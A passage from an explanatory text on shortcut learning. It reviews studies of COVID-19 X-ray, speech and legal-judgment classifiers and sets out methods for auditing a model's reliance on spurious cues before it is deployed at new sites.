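In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published designs on less confounded data. The 20,515 training X-rays came from 25 British hospital centres and were held in a national database that contained both positive and negative cases. They tested the models on held-out images from that database and on images from two hospitals that had supplied no training data. The table gives the AUCs.

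| Test images | Number | Best design (Xception) | Range over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, same database | 824 | 0.75 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Leeds, England | 11,204 | 0.78 | 0.65–0.78 |
| Granada, Spain | 852 | 0.71 | 0.59–0.71 |

Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90. Most of the difference from those scores already appears in the held-out test, before any testing at a new hospital. This is consistent with the original scores depending heavily on shortcuts. However, the tasks were not identical, and the British images included many difficult cases.

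The drop in Spain is harder to explain. In the British data, an X-ray was labelled positive if the patient had a positive laboratory test between 14 days before it and 28 days after it, while in the Spanish data the test had to be within 24 hours of the X-ray. The Spanish set also included 76 infected patients whose X-rays looked normal to radiologists. Xception missed 99% of them, which is to be expected of any model when the disease isn't visible.

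Projection may have contributed too. In the training data, 83% of positive images but 65% of negative ones were front-to-back, a view that hospitals use when a patient is too ill to stand in the usual position. All the Spanish images were back-to-front, so a model could no longer use projection to tell the classes apart. Xception also produced more false positives on front-to-back images in Leeds. This is consistent with the model relying on projection, but patients who are too ill to stand may also have other lung diseases that look like COVID-19.

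Harkness and colleagues made saliency maps for Xception's correct positive predictions in Leeds. The maps highlighted the lower lungs, which is reasonable, and the borders of the heart, whose appearance varies with projection. The more detailed of two methods also highlighted annotations, heart-monitor wires and breathing tubes. A breathing tube is a plausible shortcut because it indicates that the patient is very sick. But the researchers didn't test whether removing the tubes or wires from the images changed the predictions, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the marker swap.

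They retrained the three best designs on images cropped to a box around the lungs. All three then did slightly worse in Leeds, and two did slightly better in Spain. Cropping had helped more with camera traps, where it reduced the loss at new sites by about half. With cropped images, Xception's error rate on patients with other kinds of pneumonia rose from 0.40 to 0.51, and it raised more false alarms on front-to-back images.

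The researchers suggest that performance in Leeds fell because cropping removed useful shortcuts such as annotations. That is possible, but the cropped images still contained many potential shortcuts, including tubes, bone density and the shape of the heart. Developers therefore can't assume that cropping an image to the relevant organ removes the spurious features.

### Silence in clinical speech recordings

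The same problem occurs in sound. Researchers train classifiers to detect conditions such as depression or Parkinson's disease from speech recordings. An earlier study had detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of one collection of recordings. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, checked whether this happens in five other collections. They trained one classifier on full recordings and another on only the stretches where a speech detector found no speech. They used different speakers for training and testing.

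The table gives weighted F1 scores for one set of 88 acoustic features. This measure combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class, then averages those scores, weighted by class size. A perfect score is 1. The last collection has no healthy speakers, so the task there was to identify where the recording took place.

| Collection | Task | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only |
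|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired speech) | 15 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The results for TORGO and NeuroVoz are troubling, because removing the speech should make a speech disorder much harder to detect. The NeuroVoz result is especially surprising because its creators reported recording everyone with the same equipment in the same surroundings. The silent stretches might still contain breathing or faint speech, which could carry some real information about the patient.

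The classifier trained on silence predicted depression no better than a program that always answers "not depressed". About 76% of the speakers in DAIC-WOZ were not depressed, so such a program would score about 0.66 on a test set with the same proportions. The TORGO scores are uncertain because holding out a fifth of the 15 speakers leaves only about three people in the test set.

Jouaiti and Ma used Shapley values to look for the cue in TORGO. The most important features concerned loudness, which depends on the microphone's position and settings. To test whether loudness was the cue, they equalised the loudness of the recordings. The scores didn't fall (0.83 for full recordings and 0.92 for silence), and other acoustic features now had the highest Shapley values for full recordings.

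This test shows that a classifier can do well on this collection without differences in overall loudness, presumably because other features carry similar information. It doesn't show whether the first classifier relied on loudness. Testing that directly would mean leaving the first classifier unchanged and altering only the loudness of the test recordings. It's also unclear whether loudness is spurious, since dysarthria can affect how loudly a person speaks. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they haven't identified the exact cues. They also didn't test the classifiers on a different collection, so the study doesn't show how much performance would drop elsewhere.

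### Giveaway phrases in tribunal judgments

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) audited models that predict whether a claim in a UK employment tribunal will succeed. Such a model would help someone decide whether to bring a claim. But researchers can rarely get claim forms and other early documents, so they train models on text from judgments, which judges write after deciding the case. A phrase such as "claimant failed to" can reveal the result.

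The researchers used 33,158 claims. A language model had summarised the facts of each case, with instructions to leave out the outcome. The best classifier they could inspect was a linear model whose features were 5,000 three-word phrases. As in the small model of bobcats and coyotes, each feature's weight gives its effect on the score. Another language model picked 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, and these were more likely than other phrases to have very large weights.

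Watson and colleagues then removed the 200 phrases at different stages. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three possible outcomes (win, loss and other), here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Text available | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.3 |
| 200 phrases removed from the test cases only | 60.9 |
| 200 phrases removed before training | 61.6 |
| Only the 200 phrases | 56.1 |
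| Legal experts reading the same summaries | about 51 |

A model using only the 200 phrases could beat the legal experts, but this shows only that the phrases contain a lot of information about the outcome. The second row measures how much the original model relies on them, and the loss there is just 1.4 points. Removing the phrases before training causes an even smaller loss, 0.7 points, because the new model can learn to use the remaining text.

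The researchers conclude that judgments can still be used as training data if someone audits them. That may be too optimistic, because the remaining text may contain giveaways that the language model missed. Two legal reviewers checked 30 of the phrases and agreed on 73% of them. The language model agreed with one reviewer on 67% and with the other, a law professor, on only 53%.

The list probably also includes harmless phrases. One example, "unauthorised deduction from", describes a common type of claim, and a claimant could use it before any hearing. The audit therefore gives good evidence that the model uses some giveaway phrases, but it can't show how well the model would predict undecided cases. Testing that would require documents written before the decision.

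### What gets published

In all these cases, the suspicious features came from how people collected or wrote the data. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) similarly reports that the collection site or imaging device was often a greater concern than patient characteristics such as age or sex. The researchers also had reason to suspect the data before they used an explanation method. DeGrave and colleagues already had a general suspicion about the source of the images, but their explanations identified specific cues, such as the position of the shoulders.

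Such cases are a poor guide to how often audits succeed. If 100 models rely on a shortcut and audits catch 20 of them, researchers might publish several of those 20 cases, while the other 80 models would appear sound and attract no attention. If audits caught 80 instead, the published cases could look much the same. False alarms are also hard to count, because a team that investigates a suspicious heatmap and finds nothing wrong has little reason to write a paper about it.

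Papers that introduce a new model sometimes include an audit that finds no problem. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), in *COVID-Net*, used an explanation method to audit their COVID-19 classifier and reported that it wasn't relying on markup symbols or imaging artefacts. Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, later retrained two versions of the network on X-rays with the lungs deleted. Both versions still detected 94% of the COVID-19 cases, compared with 87% and 89% when trained on whole images.

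Sadre and colleagues also covered the lungs with plain boxes, because the outline of the missing lungs might have helped the classifier. The two versions detected 88% and 92%. This shows that the data contained plenty of shortcuts, which makes the developers' favourable audit much less convincing. It doesn't prove that the original classifier ignored the lungs, because a network trained without them has to use something else. The Allen School's account mentions evidence that several hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

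Successful audits can also go almost unnoticed if they happen early, because they leave no failure at a new hospital for anyone to study. *COVIDNet-CT*, which introduces a similar classifier for CT scans, mentions in passing that explanations had shown the first networks to be relying on patient tables and imaging artefacts. The developers replaced those networks before publishing the final one.

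## Do audit findings predict failure when the shift is not known in advance?

DeGrave and colleagues found the shortcuts in COVID-19 models only after an external test had revealed the failure. A developer would rather find them before using the model at a new hospital. An audit cannot show which associations will break there. But an auditor who has measured how much a model relies on one feature can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much accuracy is at risk if that feature's link with the label weakens.

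### From reliance to lost accuracy

In the bobcat and coyote example, let *q* be the share of images in which the background agrees with the label. Let *A* be the model's accuracy on those images and *C* its accuracy on images in which the background conflicts with the label. Overall,

accuracy = *qA* + (1 − *q*)*C*

If *q* changes to *q′* at a new site and nothing else changes, then

change in accuracy = (*q′* − *q*) × (*A* − *C*)

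The gap *A* − *C* can't exceed the flip rate. Suppose the model classifies every image twice, once with an agreeing background and once with a conflicting one. The gap is the share of images it gets right only with the agreeing background, minus the share it gets right only with the conflicting one. Both shares include only images whose prediction changes with the background, and the flip rate counts all such images. A model with a flip rate of 4% could therefore lose at most 4 percentage points of accuracy, however far *q* fell.

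This link is an illustration rather than a published theorem, and it rests on three assumptions:

- The balance of bobcats and coyotes is the same at both sites.
- At each site, *q* is the same for bobcats as for coyotes.
- Given the label, the rest of the image is independent of the background and looks the same at both sites.

Together they mean that agreeing and conflicting images differ only in their backgrounds. The table compares the shortcut model with a hypothetical model that relies on the background much less.

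| | Shortcut model | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the background agrees | 100% | 96% |
| Accuracy when it conflicts | 0% | 76% |
| Gap | 100 points | 20 points |
| Overall accuracy at *q* = 0.95 | 95% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy at *q* = 0.5 | 50% | 86% |
| Overall accuracy at *q* = 0.05 | 5% | 77% |

Both models score 95% on a held-out test, but the gap distinguishes them without any guess about the new site. The developer should prefer the hypothetical model unless there is good reason to expect *q* to rise. If *q* reached 1, the shortcut model would score 4 points higher.

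Measuring the gap on ordinary test images is imprecise because conflicting images are rare. A held-out test of 1,000 images would contain about 50, and an accuracy of 76% on that many has a margin of error of about 12 points. If the auditor can swap the backgrounds, all 1,000 images have a conflicting version, and the margin shrinks to less than 3 points. The flip rate doesn't require labels, but it gives only an upper limit on the gap. A one-sided flip rate, such as the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used for planted cues, can't serve as that limit by itself because it ignores changes in the other direction.

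### Shifts that the formula leaves out

The third assumption fails for the model with the score 2*bt*, which uses the background one way by day and the opposite way by night. Suppose *bt* matches the label in 95% of training images. The background alone then matches the label in only half of them, and the model's accuracy is 95% in both halves. The gap is zero, so the formula predicts no loss. But if the day and night pattern disappears at a new site, accuracy falls to 50%, even though *q* is still 0.5. The model's flip rate is 100%, which would have warned the auditor that it depends on the background.

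Many other shifts don't involve the background. If a blurrier camera made the animal evidence 70% reliable instead of 90%, the accuracy of a model that used only the animal would also fall from 90% to 70%. The formula also leaves out new species, kinds of scenery that never occurred in training, and any cue that nobody tested. In the camera-trap comparison, the classifiers still lost at least 11 points at a new site after the researchers removed the backgrounds.

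A model can also fail because its scores shift as a whole. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. At Stanford, their convolutional network still ranked patients with fluid in the lung tissue (oedema) fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. But at the decision threshold they had tuned on NIH images, it detected only 0.8% of the cases, compared with 42.4% at NIH.

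### Does attribution in the right place predict accuracy?

Auditors often check whether the attribution falls on the part of the image that an expert would use, which is easier than measuring a flip rate. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected models that do better on this check to also do better after a shift, and they tested this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

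The first real task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, one Spanish and one American. The Spanish collection supplied 90% of the positive images in training, and the American one supplied 90% in the test set. The second task was to detect pneumonia, with the same kind of reversal between front-to-back and back-to-front images. Both shifts are severe, equivalent to *q* falling from 0.9 to 0.1.

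They compared ordinary training with five methods that discourage a network from using anything outside a mask of the relevant region. The masks for pneumonia were boxes that experts drew, and the mask for the heart task was a circle that excluded the edges of the image.

- **Masked** trains on images whose pixels outside the mask have been shuffled.
- **ActDiff** penalises differences between the network's internal features for the masked and the original image.
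- **Adversarial** trains the network so that a second network can't tell from those features which version it received.
- **GradMask** and **RRR** penalise input gradients outside the mask.

To measure mask overlap, the researchers kept as many of the highest-attribution pixels as the mask contained. They then divided the area shared by these pixels and the mask by the total area that either covered. A perfect match scores 1. A random map scores about 0.33 if the mask covers half the image and about 0.05 if it covers a tenth, so overlaps for the two tasks aren't comparable. The table gives test AUCs and overlaps for integrated gradients, averaged over ten training runs.

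| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

ActDiff is the clearest counterexample. For pneumonia, it raised the AUC from 0.20, far worse than chance, to 0.68, while heatmap overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02, so an auditor who chose between these networks by their heatmaps would have rejected the best one.

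AUC and overlap rose together in a synthetic task, where the network had to count crosses and a small box in one corner revealed the answer. But the networks trained on masked images learned to count correctly even though their maps still highlighted the box. In the real data, Viviano and colleagues found no relationship between AUC and overlap across training runs, and concluded that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image.

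"No relationship" may be slightly too strong. Across the six averages in the table, the correlation between AUC and overlap is about 0.5 for the heart task and −0.1 for pneumonia, though six points are too few to establish either. The researchers also trained ordinary networks on data in which site or view carried no information. These networks had higher overlap than the biased ones, at 0.42 versus 0.33 for the heart task and 0.10 versus 0.05 for pneumonia. Overlap therefore changed as expected when the bias was removed from the training data, but it was a poor guide to AUC when the training method changed.

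The researchers list several limits of their study. They used small samples, very large shifts and only medical images. Their training methods couldn't remove cues inside the mask, and results varied widely between runs. They also tuned each method on images with the same reversed correlation as the test set, which a developer can't do without knowing the shift. When they instead used validation images that resembled the training data, ordinary networks scored 0.96 in validation and 0.64 in the test for the heart task, and 0.92 and 0.37 for pneumonia.

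### Why mask overlap doesn't measure reliance

Overlap scores and flip rates can diverge, as they do in the small models. The shortcut model *a* + 3*b* and the harmless model *a* + 3*b*² − 3 have the same attributions for a typical bobcat picture, and therefore the same overlap scores, but their flip rates are 100% and 0% respectively.

A real network can also pick up a site's characteristics from inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues suggest that their networks learned filters from the permitted region that also responded to similar features outside it. If one hospital's images have higher contrast, for example, a network can detect that in the lungs as well as in the shoulders.

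Chapagai and colleagues tested a related idea, that a heatmap in the wrong place might identify individual errors at a new hospital. They fixed their main hypotheses before the analysis and used a measure that corrects for the size of the region:

enrichment = share of attribution inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

Uniform attribution gives an enrichment of 1. The convolutional network's median enrichment was 1.55–1.67 at all three sites, for both correct and wrong positive findings. The table gives AUCs for distinguishing correct positive findings from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence is the distance between the network's score and the decision threshold. For the last row, the researchers trained an error detector on NIH images using confidence and the network's consistency on mirrored images, then added enrichment.

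| | NIH (training site) | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Change from adding enrichment to the detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

Adding enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi because the relationship had reversed. After accounting for confidence, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi. The researchers think much of this difference reflects which diseases the network flagged at each hospital, since enrichment was close to useless within a single disease at both sites. For a vision transformer, enrichment added almost nothing at any site. Across both networks and all three sites, the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011.

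This is strong evidence against using such maps to catch individual errors, but it doesn't directly test whether they reveal shortcuts. A false positive can come from a real lung shadow that looks like disease, and the map then correctly highlights the chest.

### Training for explanations that agree across sites

A model with consistent explanations at several known sites might also work at an unknown one. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, tested this idea with pictures from four camera-trap sites, training on three and testing on the fourth. They first showed that explanations get worse at a new site. For an ordinary network, they added pixels to a blurred picture in the order Grad-CAM ranked them and measured how quickly the score for the correct class rose. This measure of fidelity was 0.778 at known sites and 0.584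 at new ones. Explanations that look trustworthy during an audit may therefore be less trustworthy once the model is in use.

The DRE training method takes two pictures *x*₁ and *x*₂ of the same species from different sites and blends them into τ*x*₁ + (1 − τ)*x*₂, where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. It penalises the network if the explanation of the blend differs from the two pictures' separate explanations blended in the same proportions. A second penalty keeps the explanations sparse, because explanations that spread attribution evenly over every picture would avoid the first penalty but be useless.

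Average accuracy at the unseen site rose from 46.1% to 53.0%. The gain was 14.3 points at one site and 0.2 at another. Blending pictures without the explanation penalties reached only 47.9%, so the penalties seem to help. But when the researchers tested each penalty separately on general photographs from four collections, the results didn't support consistency as a predictor. The inconsistency score below is relative to ordinary training, and lower is better.

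| Training | Inconsistency | Accuracy on the unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 74.6% |
| Consistency penalty only | 0.909 | 78.1% |
| Sparsity penalty only | 0.364 | 71.2% |
| Both (DRE) | 0.773 | 80.2% |

The network with by far the most consistent explanations was the least accurate. Penalising inconsistency may be useful during training, but a low inconsistency score doesn't show that a finished model will transfer.

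### Estimating the loss without naming a cue

None of these approaches predicts a number for the new site. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, try to do so without external data and without a suspected cue. They assume that real medical evidence lies in the structure of the data, such as the shape of a heart, and that spurious evidence survives when the structure is gone. The method has three steps:

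1. Train and test a model in the usual way, which gives its source AUC.
2. Randomly shuffle the pixels of every X-ray (or the time points of every heart trace, or the words and letters of every document), then train and test a new model of the same type on the shuffled data.
3. Treat any success above chance as the contribution of shortcuts, and subtract it:

estimated external AUC = source AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

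Shuffling an image's pixels keeps its mixture of bright and dark pixels but destroys everything else. A doctor can't read a shuffled image, so an AUC well above 0.5 on shuffled images is suspicious. The researchers compared the estimates with real results from other datasets. Some rows of the table don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Training data and external test | Source | Shuffled | Estimated | Actual |
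|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays: CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Chest X-rays: CheXpert to NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans: lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
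| Discharge notes: readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Average, all datasets | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the source AUC was about 0.20 too high and the estimate 0.04 too low. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the second figure, and the average absolute error of the estimates over all 11 comparisons was about 0.05. Guessing 0.70 every time would have been only slightly worse, with an average error of about 0.06, although nobody could have known to guess 0.70. The estimates' correlation with the actual results is more impressive, at about 0.7. For the source AUCs it is about −0.3, meaning that models with higher source AUCs tended to do worse elsewhere.

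The largest error was for heart traces, where the estimate was close to chance but the actual AUC was 0.70. A plausible reason is that the method counted real evidence as a shortcut, since thickened heart muscle, one of the two conditions in that task, often produces larger voltages, and shuffling preserves voltages. Consistent with this, models trained on shuffled data scored 0.52 on average on shuffled external data, but 0.60 for heart traces. The method also did worse than the plain source AUC in both comparisons that started from CheXpert alone, where the real drop was only 0.02–0.03.

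Ong Ly and colleagues point out that the shuffling method misses any cue that doesn't alter the mixture of values, and that it can't predict changes unrelated to how the data were acquired, such as a hospital's switch from CT to MRI. Where shuffling is unsuitable, they suggest other transformations, such as hiding the lungs when the task is to detect pneumonia. Sadre and colleagues did almost the same thing for COVID-19, and training on the silent parts of speech recordings follows the same logic.

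All of these are ablations, which remove information and retrain, rather than explanations of the finished model. They measure how much spurious information is available to a model of that type. Suppose *b* in the small example is background brightness, which survives shuffling, and performance is measured by accuracy instead of AUC. A model trained on the shuffled pictures would reach 95%. For the shortcut model, the estimate is 95 − 95 + 50 = 50%, which is correct for a site where *b* is uninformative. For a model that ignores the background, the estimate is 90 − 95 + 50 = 45%, although its accuracy would stay at 90%. The estimate also doesn't identify the cue, so a developer who gets a bad result still has to look for it.

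### Forecasting a shift that someone has named

Forecasts can be more accurate if the developer knows what will change. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used a generative model to show what a patient's X-ray would have looked like from a different scanner, or if the record had listed the other sex. The model compresses the image, changes only the recorded attribute and reconstructs the image, which largely preserves the patient's anatomy. The researchers measured how much a classifier's performance changed on the edited images and compared this with the change on real images from the other scanner or sex. They matched the real groups for pneumonia and age in the chest X-rays, and for breast density in the mammograms, so these differences wouldn't distort the comparison.

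The table gives the correlation between predicted and real changes in performance. For comparison, it includes the best result from simple distortions such as blur or extra contrast, the usual way to test robustness. The last column shows how often the edited images correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall.

| Shift | Edited images | Best simple distortion | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
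| Chest X-rays: scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Chest X-rays: recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Chest X-rays: both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammograms: scanner | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

These are good forecasts, and they don't require the developer to know which property of the scanner's images matters. But the correlations probably overstate how well the method ranks similar classifiers. Performance fell when classifiers moved to one chest scanner and rose with the other, so a method could get a high correlation mostly by separating the two cases. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was only 0.49 for the same data. For one mammography scanner, the edited images also clearly underestimated the loss.

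The main limitation is that the generative model was trained on images from the target scanners, though without disease labels. The method replaces a labelled external test with unlabelled images, which are often much easier to get, but it can't forecast what will happen with a scanner that has no collected images.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) starts even later, once the shift has happened. It estimates a deployed model's current performance by applying the observed changes to labelled data. It distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the model's inputs, because the two can look alike but need different remedies. This can help with monitoring, but it gives no warning before deployment.

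### Forecasting from inside the model

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge explanation methods partly by whether they predict failures before anyone observes them. They rate four families of methods that examine or constrain a model's internals, and conclude that none is yet falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They give the lowest rating to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weights different parts of its input.

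Results for attention were more favorable in an experiment with small transformers. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also follow an opening bracket that it can match. The training strings satisfied either both rules or neither, so a held-out test couldn't show which rule a network had learned, and all 270 scored at least 99%. On new strings such as "())(", which satisfy only the counting rule, some networks followed one rule and some the other.

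The researchers tried to predict which rule each network would follow on new strings, using only its attention on familiar ones. They looked for attention heads, the units that compute attention weights, that consistently distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. However, 32% of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

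They also tested the forecasts on networks they hadn't used to develop them. The table gives AUCs for predicting which networks had learned the nesting rule.

| Information used | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Training settings predicted failure better than attention did for networks built like those already studied, so inspecting their internals was unnecessary. Attention was more useful for networks with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters).

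The heads that predicted the nesting rule did not always help the network follow it. When the researchers replaced attention with equal weights, networks with one kind of head followed the rule less often on the new strings, as expected. Networks with the other kind followed it more often, so their attention had been suppressing the rule it predicted. A feature of a network can therefore predict its behaviour without causing it. In a second task, turning English statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted which rule networks followed, but disabling it had almost no effect.

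This complicates the case for both intervention tests and attention. Equalising attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effect there was only weakly correlated with its effect on the new ones (0.24). Of the 30 single-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They didn't use this rule on familiar strings, where it would have failed on half of the invalid ones, so an audit that tested only familiar inputs could have missed it completely.

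*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to predict whether language models would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. Internal features that played a causal role in the models' behaviour predicted this better than features chosen without regard to cause. This result is compatible with the bracket study's because that study had a different task, predicting which rule a whole network would follow rather than whether particular answers would be correct.

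The bracket study is a proof of concept in an artificial setting. The researchers knew both candidate rules, so they knew what kind of attention to look for, and they could check that sign against hundreds of networks whose behaviour on new strings they had already measured. A developer with one finished model and no list of the rules it might have learned has neither advantage.

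## How should an audit be run before deployment?

An audit should turn each measurement of a model's reliance on a feature into a prediction that later data could prove wrong. The procedure below combines the methods and controls from the studies above, but nobody has tested it from start to finish.

1. List the sources of the data and everything that could differ between them, such as equipment, staff, dates and file formats. For medical devices, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance document from the US regulator, recommends naming each clinical site, giving the dates of collection and describing the dataset's limitations. A property that differs between sources is a suspect if the sources also have different shares of each label.
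2. Compute attributions for a large sample of inputs, group similar ones and look at examples from each group. Add any new suspects to the list, but don't treat them as findings yet.
3. For each suspected cue, gather inputs that contain it and inputs that don't. A random sample may contain no examples of a rare cue.
4. Change the cue and keep everything else fixed. Use an ICE curve if the cue varies continuously, and otherwise add, remove or swap it. Make random edits of the same size to the same inputs as a control.
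5. Calculate the flip rate with a confidence interval, and check whether the score moves consistently in one direction.
6. Repeat the test on a comparison model that is known not to use the cue, for instance because its training data gave it no reason to.
7. Write down where the model should fail and by how much, before looking at any external results.
8. Check that prediction on whatever external data exist.

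Grouping attributions can reveal cues that nobody was looking for. Delzer and Bender grouped attributions for lymph-node images, hoping to separate two hospitals by the colour of their slides. One group instead contained only images with a black bar across them, all from the same class. For pictures of faces, the groups often followed background colour rather than the person's gender. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers had to draw the boundaries by eye, and an audit should allow time for this.

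Testing a long list of suspected cues also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 irrelevant cues at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to look important by chance, so the report should state how many cues were tested. Checking existing counter-examples first, as in *UNMASK*'s screening stage, can shorten the list. Developers can manipulate explanations to pass an audit, which is one reason for someone else to choose the inputs and make the edits.

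### A worked example

Suppose an auditor is testing a classifier for two species. The auditor picks 400 held-out pictures in which the background agrees with the label, and replaces each background with the other species' usual scenery. The predicted class changes in 80 pictures, so the flip rate is 80 ÷ 400 = 20%. Its 95% interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 400) = 0.20 ± 0.039

or about 16% to 24%. Random edits that alter the same number of pixels by a similar amount change only 12 predictions, or 3%. The difference is 17 percentage points, with an interval of about 13 to 21.

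This is good evidence that the model relies on something the swap changed, and that general damage to the picture explains little of the effect. It is weaker evidence that the scenery itself matters, because pasting an animal into another picture can leave a visible edge or mismatched lighting, which random edits may not imitate. A better control is to swap in a different background of the same kind, such as one rocky slope for another. If that changed 15% of predictions, the pasting would probably account for most of the original 20%. The comparison model also helps, because it shows how the edits affect a model that is not expected to rely on the scenery.

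The interval accounts only for chance in which pictures the auditor picked, and it assumes that the pictures are independent, which camera-trap pictures often aren't. If the 400 pictures came from ten cameras, 40 from each, and the results for pictures from the same camera had a correlation of 0.1, the set would carry about as much information as 82 independent pictures. The interval would then widen to roughly 11% to 29%.

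A flip rate of 20% means that the swap changed 20% of the model's predictions, not that 20% of them are wrong or that accuracy will fall by 20 points at a new site. To predict the loss of accuracy, the auditor also needs the labels. Suppose the model classified 380 of the 400 pictures correctly before the swap and 308 afterwards. The swap turned 76 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones, so the gap in accuracy is 18 points. If the background agrees with the label in 95% of held-out pictures but only 50% of pictures at a new site, the accuracy formula gives a loss of 0.45 × 18, or about 8 points, from 94% to 86%.

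The auditor should write down the predicted gap as well as the predicted loss. A blurry camera could lower accuracy by 8 points even in a model that ignores scenery, but such a model should not be 18 points less accurate on pictures with conflicting backgrounds than on the others. With 200 external pictures of each kind, the margin of error for the gap is about 7 points. If no gap appears, the swap probably measured something other than reliance on scenery.

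If the flip rate had been close to the 3% for random edits, the auditor could have concluded only that the model didn't rely heavily on the kinds of scenery tried. The model could still have relied on the time stamp.

### Choosing what to do about a finding

The developer can collect other data, crop or mask the input, retrain the model, restrict its use or decide not to deploy it.

Collecting more data helps most if the new examples break the association, for example pictures of bobcats in the coyotes' usual scenery. More pictures from the same cameras mostly repeat the association. Cropping takes less work than collecting data, but it can't remove a cue inside the crop, and it helped much more with camera-trap pictures than with COVID-19 X-rays.

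Restricting where the model is used makes sense if the association is stable in a known set of places. The developer has to name those places and keep checking them, because scenery changes even in front of a fixed camera. The developer shouldn't deploy the model if the predicted loss is still too large for the intended use, or if nobody can say where the association holds.

### Retraining with counterexamples

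Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use counterfactual explanations to make the training examples that a biased dataset lacks. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), works as follows:

1. For each training image, generate a counterfactual that changes the model's prediction. They use SCE, the method that found the background cue in pictures of squares.
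2. Ask a teacher, ideally a human expert, whether the correct label has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the counterfactual to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the model on the enlarged dataset, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose a counterfactual turns a blond woman into a blond man, and the model stops predicting "blond". The teacher can see that the hair is still blond, so the picture becomes a new training example of a blond man. The teacher doesn't have to know in advance that gender is the problem.

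Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other methods on the nine versions of five datasets they had used to test SpRAy. Unlike CFKD, the other methods require labels for the cue:

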